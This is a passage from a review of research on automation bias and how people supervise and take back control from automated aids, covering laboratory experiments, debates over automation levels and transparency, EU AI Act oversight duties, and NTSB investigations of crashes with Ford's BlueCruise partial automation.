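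The second experiment, with 88 engineering students, tested this more directly. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and the researchers asked what the readings had shown. Of the five who had opened all the necessary data and still accepted the diagnosis, only one could report the contradiction correctly, and he could not clearly explain his decision. Three others said that the flow of nitrogen had been normal, when it had been much too low. The wrong diagnosis would have led them to expect a normal flow. Of the 77 participants who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings.

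Those three students resemble the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that never appeared. They may have misread the flow when they opened it, or read it correctly and later remembered it as matching the diagnosis. The logs cannot show which happened, because they record clicks but not where people looked. The explanation that people opened the data without attending to it fits the earlier finding about gauges laid over the steering task, but the evidence for it in this experiment comes from four people.

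Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of failure in people working with current AI. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes code by itself. The agent's code sometimes contained a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that made the automatic tests fail, but they often missed defects the tests did not catch, while feeling highly confident. Some made only general checks or never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others had the evidence but misread it.

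Programming differs from steering a machine because code does not change while the programmer thinks. Programmers also have no fixed list of readings that would verify the code, so they have to work out what to check as well as remember to check it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a robot-arm user would accept a wrong suggestion. They do suggest that seeing code pass a routine test can reassure people much as the green light did in the engine-monitoring experiments.

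### Warnings, crews and accountability

Telling people that an aid makes mistakes has not been enough to stop them from following its wrong advice. Skitka's students knew their aid made mistakes but still followed most of its wrong instructions. The Berlin participants also knew this about their aid, and about three-quarters of those in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

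More specific training had mixed results. In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught students about automation bias and the errors it causes. The students then followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events that the automation failed to announce, perhaps because a wrong instruction gave them something to question, and nothing reminded them of the training when an instruction was missing. In a 2001 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, neither similar training nor on-screen prompts to verify automated information had a measurable effect on professional crews.

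The same two studies tested whether a second person helps. Pairs of students missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as students working alone, and professional crews made the same kinds of errors as single pilots. Crews also had the false memories of a fire. A second person might catch more errors by checking independently, but in a cockpit both pilots see the same message and discuss it. The watch officers and master of the *Royal Majesty* had a similar problem because they all took the ship's position from one receiver.

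Making people accountable reduced errors among students but not clearly among pilots. In another study from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when told they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In the 1998 simulator study, telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Airline pilots also answer for their flights every day, so an experimenter's instruction adds little, whereas the students had no other reason to care.

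### Practice with failures

The most promising results came from letting people experience an aid's failures. Bahner and colleagues trained 24 engineering students on the life-support system and later excluded one. They told all the students that the aid could fail. During training, the aid gave no alarm for two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the other half. In the test, it correctly announced nine faults and then missed the tenth.

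Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the unannounced fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. The practised students also looked at more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14. But they checked diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others and accepted the wrong one about as often. In an earlier experiment by the Berlin group, students who met wrong diagnoses in training then checked diagnoses more carefully, but they did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was sounding.

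So practice helped only with the kind of failure that people had practised. Like the plant operators who kept trusting the pumps that worked, they may have been reasonably judging each function separately, since an aid that misses an alarm does not necessarily make poor diagnoses. This suggests that training for a robot arm would need to include wrong suggestions as well as missing prompts. It might also need to include several kinds of wrong suggestion, although the Berlin experiments did not test whether practice with one kind helps with others.

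Students learned about as much from experiencing a real failure as from the training. When the aid missed a second fault later in the test, the share of untrained students who overlooked it fell to 22%, close to the trained group's 18%. Training therefore helped only with the first failure. That is valuable where the first failure could cause a scald or a crash, but less so where mistakes do little harm and users will soon see the aid fail anyway.

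The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues tested how long a failure's effect lasts. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. The aid then gave all the students either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. Only two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. Both of those two students had received 20 correct diagnoses, which could mean that the protection fades, but two people are too few to tell.

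In the longer sessions, trust dropped sharply after the early failure, then recovered slowly as the aid kept working. Even as their trust recovered, the students who had experienced the failure continued to make about 97% of the necessary checks, compared with 92% for the others. Practice with failures therefore does not have to leave people permanently suspicious of a good aid.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results support this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some people who had experienced a failure still made errors. But the drop from nine errors to two would be worthwhile if it lasted. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their sessions covered a few hours, while people use real aids for months or years. They did not test whether students still checked carefully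 weeks later.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

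An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties. *The National Law Review* reported that month that the Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply to systems used in areas the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure and hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that EU safety law already covers from 2 August 2028. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws, so Article 14 will not directly govern most of the control aids in these experiments.

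A provider might try to meet Article 14's awareness requirement with a warning in the manual, but the experiments suggest that this would change little. The other requirements matter more, because a person who has never had to reject a system's output may fail to do so the first time. Letting overseers practise on examples of each kind of error would be a better response to the evidence, although Article 14 does not specifically require it.

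When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The studies of crews give some reason to doubt that a second person helps, but those crews worked together. Separate checks would keep one person from simply agreeing with the other, though both could still see a resemblance because the computer had already reported a match.

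## Taking back control after the automation fails

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stop a high-risk system, but someone must then do its work. Most of the experiments with wrong advice recorded whether participants accepted or rejected it, and show little about what people do afterwards. To recover, a person must notice that something is wrong, understand the current state of the machine and its surroundings, and act effectively.

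Researchers often combine these steps into a single score, although people can manage one and fail at another. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* noticed the ship veer and switched to manual steering, but he did not know where he was.

In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk at NASA, Wickens (2021) traces the difficulties to different causes. People notice failures late because they have stopped watching a system that usually works. They understand less because they no longer make the responses themselves and because many systems do not show what they are doing or why. They may also act badly because their manual skills have faded.

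### Losing a decision aid

In Endsley and Kiris's *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying stored rules. The system then failed, and they had to decide without it. Endsley and Kiris compared several levels of automation, measuring how long decisions took after the failure and how well people understood the situation (their situation awareness). The experiment therefore mainly tested understanding and deciding. It provides little evidence about how well people notice failures, since it is hard to miss that an expert system has stopped giving advice.

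Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the automation failed. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept, and intermediate levels of automation seemed to preserve awareness better than high levels. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from actively working out decisions to passively receiving them. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in memory experiments, called the generation effect, in which people remember words better if they produced them than if they only read them.

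Participants had only the navigation task to do, so competing work cannot explain their slower decisions, although it probably caused most of the misses in the engine-monitoring experiments. A user could therefore watch an aid closely, notice immediately that it had failed, and still need time to work out what to do.

The experiment does not prove that low awareness caused the delay, since whatever made people passive could have caused both. The delay would also matter more in a car, which keeps moving while the driver thinks, than on the assistive arms with mode suggestions. Those arms stay still when the user lets go of the joystick, so a few extra seconds of thought would usually do no harm.

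A later experiment suggests that recovery depends on which part of the work the automation takes over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), 30 people did a dynamic control task in which the automation failed several times. They recovered less well when the automation had been carrying out the actions. But across all the levels compared, recovery had almost no consistent relationship with the amount of automation, and situation awareness tended to be higher with more of it. These results are hard to reconcile with a rule that more automation always means worse recovery.

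### A space robot arm with the wrong coordinates

Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, tested recovery from automation failure on a simulated robot arm of the kind astronauts use to move cargo. Thirty-six people acted as payload specialists and steered the arm to a target. The arm had six degrees of freedom, and operators had to combine three camera views to judge its position. Users of assistive arms have much the same difficulties.

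One aid recommended which cameras to use, and the other helped with the arm's path. Wickens describes three versions of the task, which differed in how much help people got with the path. In the manual version, the operator had only the target's coordinates. In another, an orange line on the screen showed the path to follow and how far the arm had strayed from it, but the operator still steered. In the most automated version, an autopilot followed the line.

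Participants practised for several hours with automation that never failed, then did seven experimental trials. The automation worked perfectly in the first six. In the seventh, the coordinates were wrong and the path led into a table. All three groups of trials contained this error. The manual operators received the wrong coordinates, the orange line showed the wrong path, and the autopilot moved the arm along that path. The warning that the arm was too close to a hazard also failed, so operators had to see the danger themselves.

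While the automation worked, people were faster and more accurate with the line than without it, and did best with the autopilot. Their workload also fell as the automation did more. When the coordinates were wrong, the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone around a hazard most often with the autopilot. The line provided much of the benefit when the automation worked and did very little harm when it failed, so Li and colleagues recommended an intermediate stage of automation.

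A failure at any of the three steps could cause a collision with the table. The operator might not have been looking, might have seen the arm approaching the table without realising that the path was wrong, or might have taken over too late. Wickens attributes much of the drop in performance to poor monitoring, and his group's model of where people look predicted the size of that drop well. But people using the line could also respond more easily, because they were already steering and only had to stop following it, while those using the autopilot had to take control first.

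The experiment was also a severe test, because it shows how well people protect themselves when the autopilot and its hazard warning fail together. In a better design, the warning would use its own measurement of the distance to the table, so it would still work when someone had entered the wrong coordinates. With a working warning, the autopilot might have done much less harm.

### Eighteen experiments turned into ranks

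Wickens calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Its main statistical support is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. It covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, including Endsley and Kiris's experiment and an early version of the results from the space robot arm.

The experiments covered very different tasks, and many did not report effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues converted both the degree of automation and the results to ranks. Manual control ranked 0. An aid ranked higher if it did more of the work at one stage, such as analysing, or if it also took over a later stage, such as choosing. They then ranked the results within each experiment, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

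For each experiment, they calculated Kendall's tau (τ), a measure of how far two rankings agree. It runs from −1, when the rankings are exactly opposed, to 1, when they are identical. If no two conditions have the same degree of automation, the formula is

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*N*(*N* − *T*)).

*N* is the number of pairs of conditions. *C* is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, *D* is the number in opposite orders, and *T* is the number that tie on the result. Suppose an experiment compares three aids, and people do significantly better with the most automated one than with either of the others, which do not differ. Two of the three pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one ties, so τ is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82.

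| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Routine performance was better with more automation in most of the experiments. It is less certain that more automation worsens performance after a breakdown. Five of the nine experiments found such a loss, and the average loss was significant (*p* = 0.03) in a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-tailed test is defensible because the researchers had predicted a loss, but nine experiments with this result are not enough to establish one.

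The figure for situation awareness is also hard to interpret. Only some of the experiments asked people directly what was going on. Onnasch and colleagues also counted omission and commission errors as signs of lost awareness, although the Berlin experiments showed that people can follow wrong advice for several reasons. Wickens describes the effect on awareness as weak and notes that a correlation between awareness and recovery does not show that one causes the other.

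### The boundary between analysing and choosing

Onnasch and colleagues then looked at six experiments that compared aids that gather or analyse information, leaving the person to choose what to do, with aids that select an action. The average correlation with routine performance was 0.68, and the correlation with manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once the aid chooses for them, and they suggested the generation effect as the reason.

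The −0.90 is less decisive than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown. Both came from Manzey's group in Berlin, with correlations of about −0.82 and −1. The icing study and the military command study also support the boundary, since both found that wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information. But they tested whether people rejected bad advice, not how well they worked once the aid was gone. The boundary is a plausible hypothesis with a little evidence for each part.

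A mode suggestion is on the riskier side of this boundary because the aid selects an action. The user can refuse it, but the pilots and students who followed wrong recommendations could have refused them too.

The space robot arm makes the classification less clear. Wickens counts the orange line as support for situation awareness, yet it showed operators exactly where to steer. Similarly, the arrow on the gripper in the 2023 experiment showed a recommended movement and left the user to push the joystick. Mode suggestions might therefore be fairly safe, based on this similarity and Endsley and Kaber's finding about carrying out actions.

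But the best suggestion in the 2023 experiment combined all the movements in one, so a user pushing the joystick forward controlled little more than the speed and when to stop. An operator who followed the orange line still had to coordinate the arm's movements, and practised doing so on every trial. If this practice is what protected people when the line was wrong, combined suggestions would protect them less than suggestions that only changed which movements the joystick controlled.

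That is a guess, because the 2023 experiment never deliberately made its suggestions fail. A test could use the same wrong target with fixed modes, simple mode suggestions and combined motions. It would need to measure separately how long users took to stop the arm, to say what was wrong and to make their first useful movement.

### Nuclear operators and a stuck valve

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students doing laboratory tasks. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) looked at the four experiments with other participants and found little support for the lumberjack effect. One of them, Sarter and Schroeder's icing study, showed a clear benefit to routine performance. A study of air traffic controllers and one of military personnel showed no effects, and in another study of military personnel, routine performance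 got worse with more automation. Only the study of air traffic controllers had supplied data on manual performance after a breakdown, and it showed no significant loss.

Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex workplaces differ in kind from simple tasks, so more laboratory data would not make the predictions reliable in such workplaces. They report that several airlines dropped fixed levels of automation from their policies because pilots combine an aircraft's automatic functions in ways that do not form a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found such levels useful, and nobody said yes. These examples show that the scales are awkward to use in design, but not how people perform when an automatic function fails.

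Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that the ranking method can support conclusions about performance, workload or awareness, though they do not explain why. One problem is that a small experiment can find a large difference that is not statistically significant, which the method then records as no effect. The air traffic controllers, for example, tended to do worse with the unreliable conflict-detection aid than without it, but the difference was not significant, so the experiment was counted as a zero. The method can therefore hide evidence both for and against the lumberjack effect.

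A designer also cannot judge from ranks whether a trade-off is worth making. In the 2023 robot-arm experiment, prompts saved about 14 seconds a trial compared with fixed modes. If the aid failed once in 100 trials, that failure would have to add more than 23 minutes to cancel the time saved on the other 99. A designer might still reject the aid because a failure could scald someone. The designer needs to know the size of the loss and the chance of injury, which a correlation of −0.34 between ranks does not provide.

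Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief valves, and the researchers compared manual work with three degrees of automation. During the test, a valve failed to close, so the automatic procedure could not continue and the crew had to deal with the fault, which caused further trouble later in the scenario. Crews handled the fault about equally well at every degree of automation, and their workload did not differ measurably. Their measured situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

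Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that a valve had failed, not the procedure system, and that an aid that still works might well help people deal with such a fault. This is a good objection if the question is what happens when an aid disappears or gives wrong advice. But failures outside the aid are common in practice. On the *Royal Majesty*, the receiver and the autopilot did what their makers had programmed them to do after the antenna cable came loose. The more important difference is that the ship's automation carried on as if nothing had happened, while the nuclear procedure stopped. The nuclear crews therefore had a strong cue that something was wrong, and the experiment tested mainly whether they could understand and fix it.

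Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. This criticism is fair, and it makes the reported rise in awareness weak evidence. But the meta-analysis also used some very indirect measures, so its standard was hardly much higher.

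Wickens and colleagues suspected that eight crews were too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, and again found no significant effect on response time or performance. That makes a large effect in this simulator unlikely. But they had not measured routine performance, so they could not test whether automation improved it while worsening performance after a failure. The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Wickens and colleagues think these reports deserved more weight because they came from experts and addressed the question directly. The reports may reflect a real difficulty that the crews overcame, or only unfamiliarity with a new system.

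Qing Tao, a nuclear engineer, compared nuclear emergency procedures on paper, in electronic form and run by a computer. With more automation, performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness decreased. This conflicts with the earlier comparison's finding on awareness, but the researchers used different procedures and tests, so neither result disproves the other.

Wickens and colleagues point out that accident reports often mention lost awareness and poor monitoring among experienced crews. These reports show that professionals can be out of the loop, but not that they would have recovered better with slightly less automation. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the evidence from complex workplaces is too weak for designers to rely on the trade-off there, but their own experiment is too limited to show that the trade-off does not exist. The laboratory studies are a closer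 comparison for a person with a joystick and a few hours of practice, and the space robot arm study is the closest.

### Displays that show what the aid is doing

If people recover badly because they do not understand what an aid is doing, a designer might show them what it is doing instead of automating less. Researchers call this transparency. Wickens uses the term to cover explanations of what the aid is doing and why, as well as clear displays of the data it uses. He asks whether transparency could improve recovery without losing any of the aid's benefit in routine operation.

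His best evidence comes from a simulated air traffic control study led by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore. In it, 48 people with air traffic experience used an aid that recommended how to keep two aircraft apart. After several blocks of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one of them too close to a third aircraft. The usual radar display shows aircraft only from above, but half the participants had an extra display that showed them from the side, with their altitudes.

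Performance dropped much less at this first failure with the side view than without it, when the drop was sharp. With the side view, participants also performed slightly better during routine operation and answered more questions about the traffic correctly. The side view thus seems to have helped when the automation failed without harming routine performance, as Wickens had hoped. Success was measured by whether participants kept the aircraft apart, so the result covers all three steps, although the answers suggest that understanding had improved.

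The side view, however, let controllers see altitude at a glance, which would be useful even without an aid, and did not explain the aid's reasoning. An assistive arm could similarly add a side camera view, so that users could see the gap between the gripper and the cup. People in the 2023 experiment had trouble judging depth in every condition, so such a view might help them more than an explanation of why the program selected one movement over another.

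Results for transparency in general are less encouraging. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The displays tested may have differed too much for the average to mean much, but designers cannot assume that adding an explanation will help.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who manage uncrewed vehicles should choose how much the aid explains. More transparency helped people judge more accurately when to use the aid's advice, but the researchers found no further gain from letting them choose the amount. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that additional information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation. This finding complicates the advice to stay on the analysing side of the boundary.

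*The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that the additional information made people more accurate only if they had scored higher on a measure of attention. That is a serious limitation if the aim is to help someone move a robot arm, because they are already concentrating hard on the gripper and the cup, and an explanation would take attention away from both.

An explanation can also make people more willing to follow an aid. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told participants in a simplified ship-navigation task which features of the situation an imperfect aid took into account. The participants followed its advice more often and did better as a result. This helps when people have been rejecting good advice, as some wheelchair users may have done at the trade fair in Düsseldorf. When people already accept nearly all of an aid's advice,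 following it more often would not help them recover from its mistakes.

Loft and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, found that greater transparency did not make decisions more accurate but led people to check the aid less. They counted this as a benefit, since people saved time without becoming less accurate. Less checking could become a problem if the aid's explanation is wrong along with its suggestion. For example, a robot arm that mistakes a bowl for a cup may display a clear explanation of how it plans to grasp the cup.

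Nearly all of these studies measured how well people used advice rather than how they took over after losing it. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) comes closer to studying recovery, using simulated air traffic control with two aids, one more automated than the other. Having both could help people when only the more automated aid failed, but it could make things worse when both failed. A robot arm could therefore pair its mode suggestions with a simple display of the distance to the nearest object, if the display had its own sensor. If both used the same camera, one bad image could produce a wrong suggestion and a display that seemed to confirm it.

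## Drivers supervising partly automated cars

Carmakers sell systems that steer and control speed for long stretches but leave the driver to watch for whatever the systems miss. On a motorway, a car travels more than 30 metres for every second the driver looks away.

Partly automated cars are at Level 2, or partial automation, on a scale from 0 to 5 published by the standards body SAE International. The car keeps to its lane, holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. The driver must keep watching the road, notice hazards and failures, and take over immediately, often without a warning. A driver may stop supervising only at Level 3 and above, and then only in the conditions for which the maker designed the system. Level 2 is already common. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report on two accidents, cites a study of 2023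 models from nine large carmakers in the United States, which found that 54% could keep themselves centred in their lane.

### Where drivers look

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared partial automation with manual driving. Nineteen took place on real roads and 22 in simulators. With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as using a phone. Their mental workload did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

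The studies behind this null result for workload disagree a lot. Some used questionnaires, while others measured heart rate, brain activity or how fast drivers responded to an extra signal. These measures can conflict even within one study. Stapel and colleagues (2019) found that their 16 drivers rated manual driving as more demanding, yet responded to the signal more slowly with automation, which normally indicates a higher workload. In an experiment by Saxby and colleagues (2013), drivers reported similar workloads with and without automation after 10 or 30 minutes, but after 50 minutes the manual drivers reported a higher workload. Supervising may be restful for some people and tiring for others, which an average effect near zero would not show.

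The findings on gaze are more consistent, though several studies found no difference. In a study of ten drivers by Gaspar and Carney (2019), individual glances at the car's displays became longer with automation, but the average total time looking away from the road did not change. In a simulator study by He and colleagues (2022), drivers with automation spent more time on a side task and also more time looking at cues that a traffic situation was about to develop. Automation seems to have freed some of their attention, and they used part of it to watch the road.

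Drivers' experience with automation may matter as much as the automation itself. Naujoks and colleagues (2016) found that automation made no overall difference to how much 32 drivers engaged in side tasks, but those already familiar with such systems did more of them when the automation was on. This fits the idea that people watch an aid less once they have seen it work for a while, though experienced users may also differ in other ways.

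In studies that let people drive as they liked, drivers may also have used the automation mainly on easy roads, where they would have looked around more anyway. A glance away does no harm if nothing happens during it. Vasta and Biondi excluded studies that examined only how drivers take over, so their results show how people supervise but not how well they cope when the car makes a mistake.

### Drivers who did not step in

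In *Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the Automated Highway System* (1999), Dick de Waard and colleagues had twenty people drive in a simulator on an imagined highway where cars steered themselves and followed one another in close formation. The drivers' heart rates and self-ratings suggested that they were less alert and making less effort than in normal driving. Then another car cut in ahead, and the automation failed to slow down. The drivers had to take over the speed control to avoid following that car at an uncomfortably short distance, but only half of them did.

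The result is striking, but we can't tell from it why ten people did nothing. Some may not have noticed the car, and others may have seen it and waited for the automation to react. Waiting was also less risky than it would be on a real road. Carmakers tell today's drivers to supervise, but the designers of automated highways intended the cars to do all the driving, so these participants had more reason not to intervene.

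Trent Victor and colleagues tested conditions closer to those in today's cars in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). In three experiments on a test track, 106 people supervised highly reliable automation while driving real cars. After about 30 minutes without incident, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to act.

Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the car or the bag while looking at it. Given the sample size, the true rate under these conditions could plausibly be between 19% and 39%.

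Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had expected the car to deal with the object. Unlike the people who missed engine failures while steering, these drivers were looking straight at the object and had no other task to distract them. An attentive driver also needs to understand that action is necessary, and observing the driver's eyes and hands does not reveal whether the driver understands this.

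It is still an inference that these drivers crashed because of what they expected. People can look at something without taking it in, as with the gauges that researchers laid over the steering task. Some drivers may also have thought a garbage bag harmless enough to run over, which would be reasonable in some traffic, but that doesn't explain the crashes into the stationary car. Whatever the reason, a camera that confirmed these drivers were looking ahead would not have shown that they were about to crash.

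### Thirty seconds on Interstate 10

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling east through San Antonio, Texas, in the middle lane of Interstate 10. The driver had switched on BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in its hands-free mode. Ford allows this mode only on certain mapped highways, and a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. The driver, a 44-year-old man on his way home to Houston, was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station.

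A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The road was straight, dry and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Its driver's alcohol level was about four times that at which Texas law presumes a driver is drunk, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped.

The investigators used the car's recorders to reconstruct the Ford driver's last half-minute before impact. The distances below are based on the assumption that the car held its impact speed of 74.7 mph (120 km/h) throughout.

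| Time before impact | Distance to the Honda | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 s | about 970 m | A chime and a visual warning told the driver to look at the road, after at least 5 s of looking away |
| 12 s | about 400 m | The Honda came into the line of sight |
| 8 s | about 270 m | A second warning, for the same reason |
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | 167 to 120 m | He looked at the central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | 120 to 107 m | He looked at the road |
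| 3.2 to 1.6 s | 107 to 53 m | He looked at the screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | 53 to 40 m | He looked at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | 40 to 7 m | He looked at the screen |
| 0.2 s to impact | 7 to 0 m | He looked at the road |

Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. The Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver, who had minor injuries, told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

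We can estimate when he lost the chance to stop. The NTSB cites a simulator study by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens, in which drivers took about 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after a short glance inside the car and about 2 seconds after a long one. At this speed the Ford covered 50 metres in 1.5 seconds, and even braking very hard, at 1 g, it needed at least another 57 metres to stop. He therefore needed at least 107 metres, and the glance that began 3.6 seconds before impact was the last that left him enough room. If he had taken 2 seconds to react, he would still have hit the Honda, but at about 18 mph. By the next glance, only a swerve could have helped, and he would have had almost no time for one.

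That glance lasted 0.4 seconds. People can sometimes recognise a hazard that quickly, depending on whether they expect one. In one laboratory study cited by the NTSB, half of the traffic scenes contained a hazard, and participants needed between a quarter and half a second to reach 80% accuracy. In another, only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, and participants missed 57% of the hazards after a brief view. A nearly empty highway at night is much closer to the conditions in the second study.

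The second warning came when the Ford was about 270 metres away, more than twice the distance it needed. If the driver had looked up then and kept looking, he could probably have avoided the crash. A woman driving ahead of him avoided a crash by changing lanes. Her estimates of how long afterwards she saw the collision in her mirror ranged from 5 to 15 seconds.

### The driver, the car and the camera

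The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond to the Honda because of distraction, which it attributed to "overreliance" on the automation. The investigators estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The true figure could be higher, because the estimate counts only the glances that the recorders revealed.

The link to overreliance is weaker. The NTSB inferred overreliance from the driver's short glances at the road, the two warnings and evidence that he understood the system. But people also look at navigation screens when they drive by hand, and nobody knows how often this man did. According to Ford's notes of a conversation with him, he insisted he had been paying attention. The meta-analysis found that drivers look away more on average when automation is on, which makes it more likely that automation contributed in this case but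 doesn't establish that it did.

The car also had limits that the driver may not have known about. BlueCruise uses adaptive cruise control to keep its distance from traffic, and Ford had designed this feature not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. At high speeds the sensors must detect objects from farther away, where they more often misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily can cause a rear-end crash. The separate emergency braking system was on, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect such a system to react to a stationary car at highway speed in the dark.

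The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system. The NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in the crash, which is true of how to operate it and of the general duty to watch the road. But the manual did not mention the 65 mph limit, and everyday use would suggest there was none, since the car brakes for slower traffic at any speed and can brake for stopped cars below 65 mph. In Lee and See's terms, trust that was well calibrated for moving traffic would have been badly calibrated for the Honda. A driver would have needed to know about the limit only to decide when it was safe to look away from the road.

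The driver-monitoring camera worked as Ford had designed it, but its design was part of the problem. It warned the driver after he had looked away for 5 seconds without a break, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. In the last 5 seconds, the driver glanced at the road three times, for a total of 1 second, and the monitor classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

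Stricter designs exist. To earn a top rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, a car must warn drivers after they look away for 3 seconds. It must also detect when they have looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and only a 2-second look at the road resets that count. Under the 3-second rule, the second warning in San Antonio would have come at least 2 seconds earlier. It is uncertain whether that would have saved the Honda's driver, because the Ford's driver had already received two warnings and gone back to the screen.

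Eight days later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars on a highway in Philadelphia and killed two people. This time the monitor recorded that the driver was looking towards the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds. A picture from the monitor's camera shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put a driver in the same position and had him look at a phone, the monitor consistently classed this as looking at the road.

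The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about over-reliance, because the driver was also drunk and driving about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Newsday reported that prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence. But the crash exposes a weakness in the monitor unrelated to alcohol, which is that a device that measures the direction of a driver's gaze cannot determine what the driver is looking at if something blocks the view.

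In March 2026 the NTSB asked the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require monitors that add up short glances away from the road and detect when a driver is looking at a phone instead of the road. It also asked Ford to prevent drivers from switching off emergency braking while BlueCruise is on. Neither recommendation is binding. NHTSA has already tightened the rules for emergency braking. From September 2029, most new cars must avoid hitting a stopped car ahead at up to 62 mph, and must start braking for one at up to about 90 mph. By the NTSB's estimate, a car that met the 62 mph requirement and braked at the same distance from 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph, which is far less likely to kill.

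### What crash counts leave out

Since July 2021, carmakers have had to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford had reported 35, and nine other carmakers had each reported fewer than ten.

These figures partly depend on which companies find out about their crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company, and 83% of its reports began that way. The data that Ford's cars sent did not include whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff read the driver's own post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The reports also don't include how far people drove with each system, so nobody can use them to calculate a crash rate or determine whether Level 2 is safer than driving by hand.

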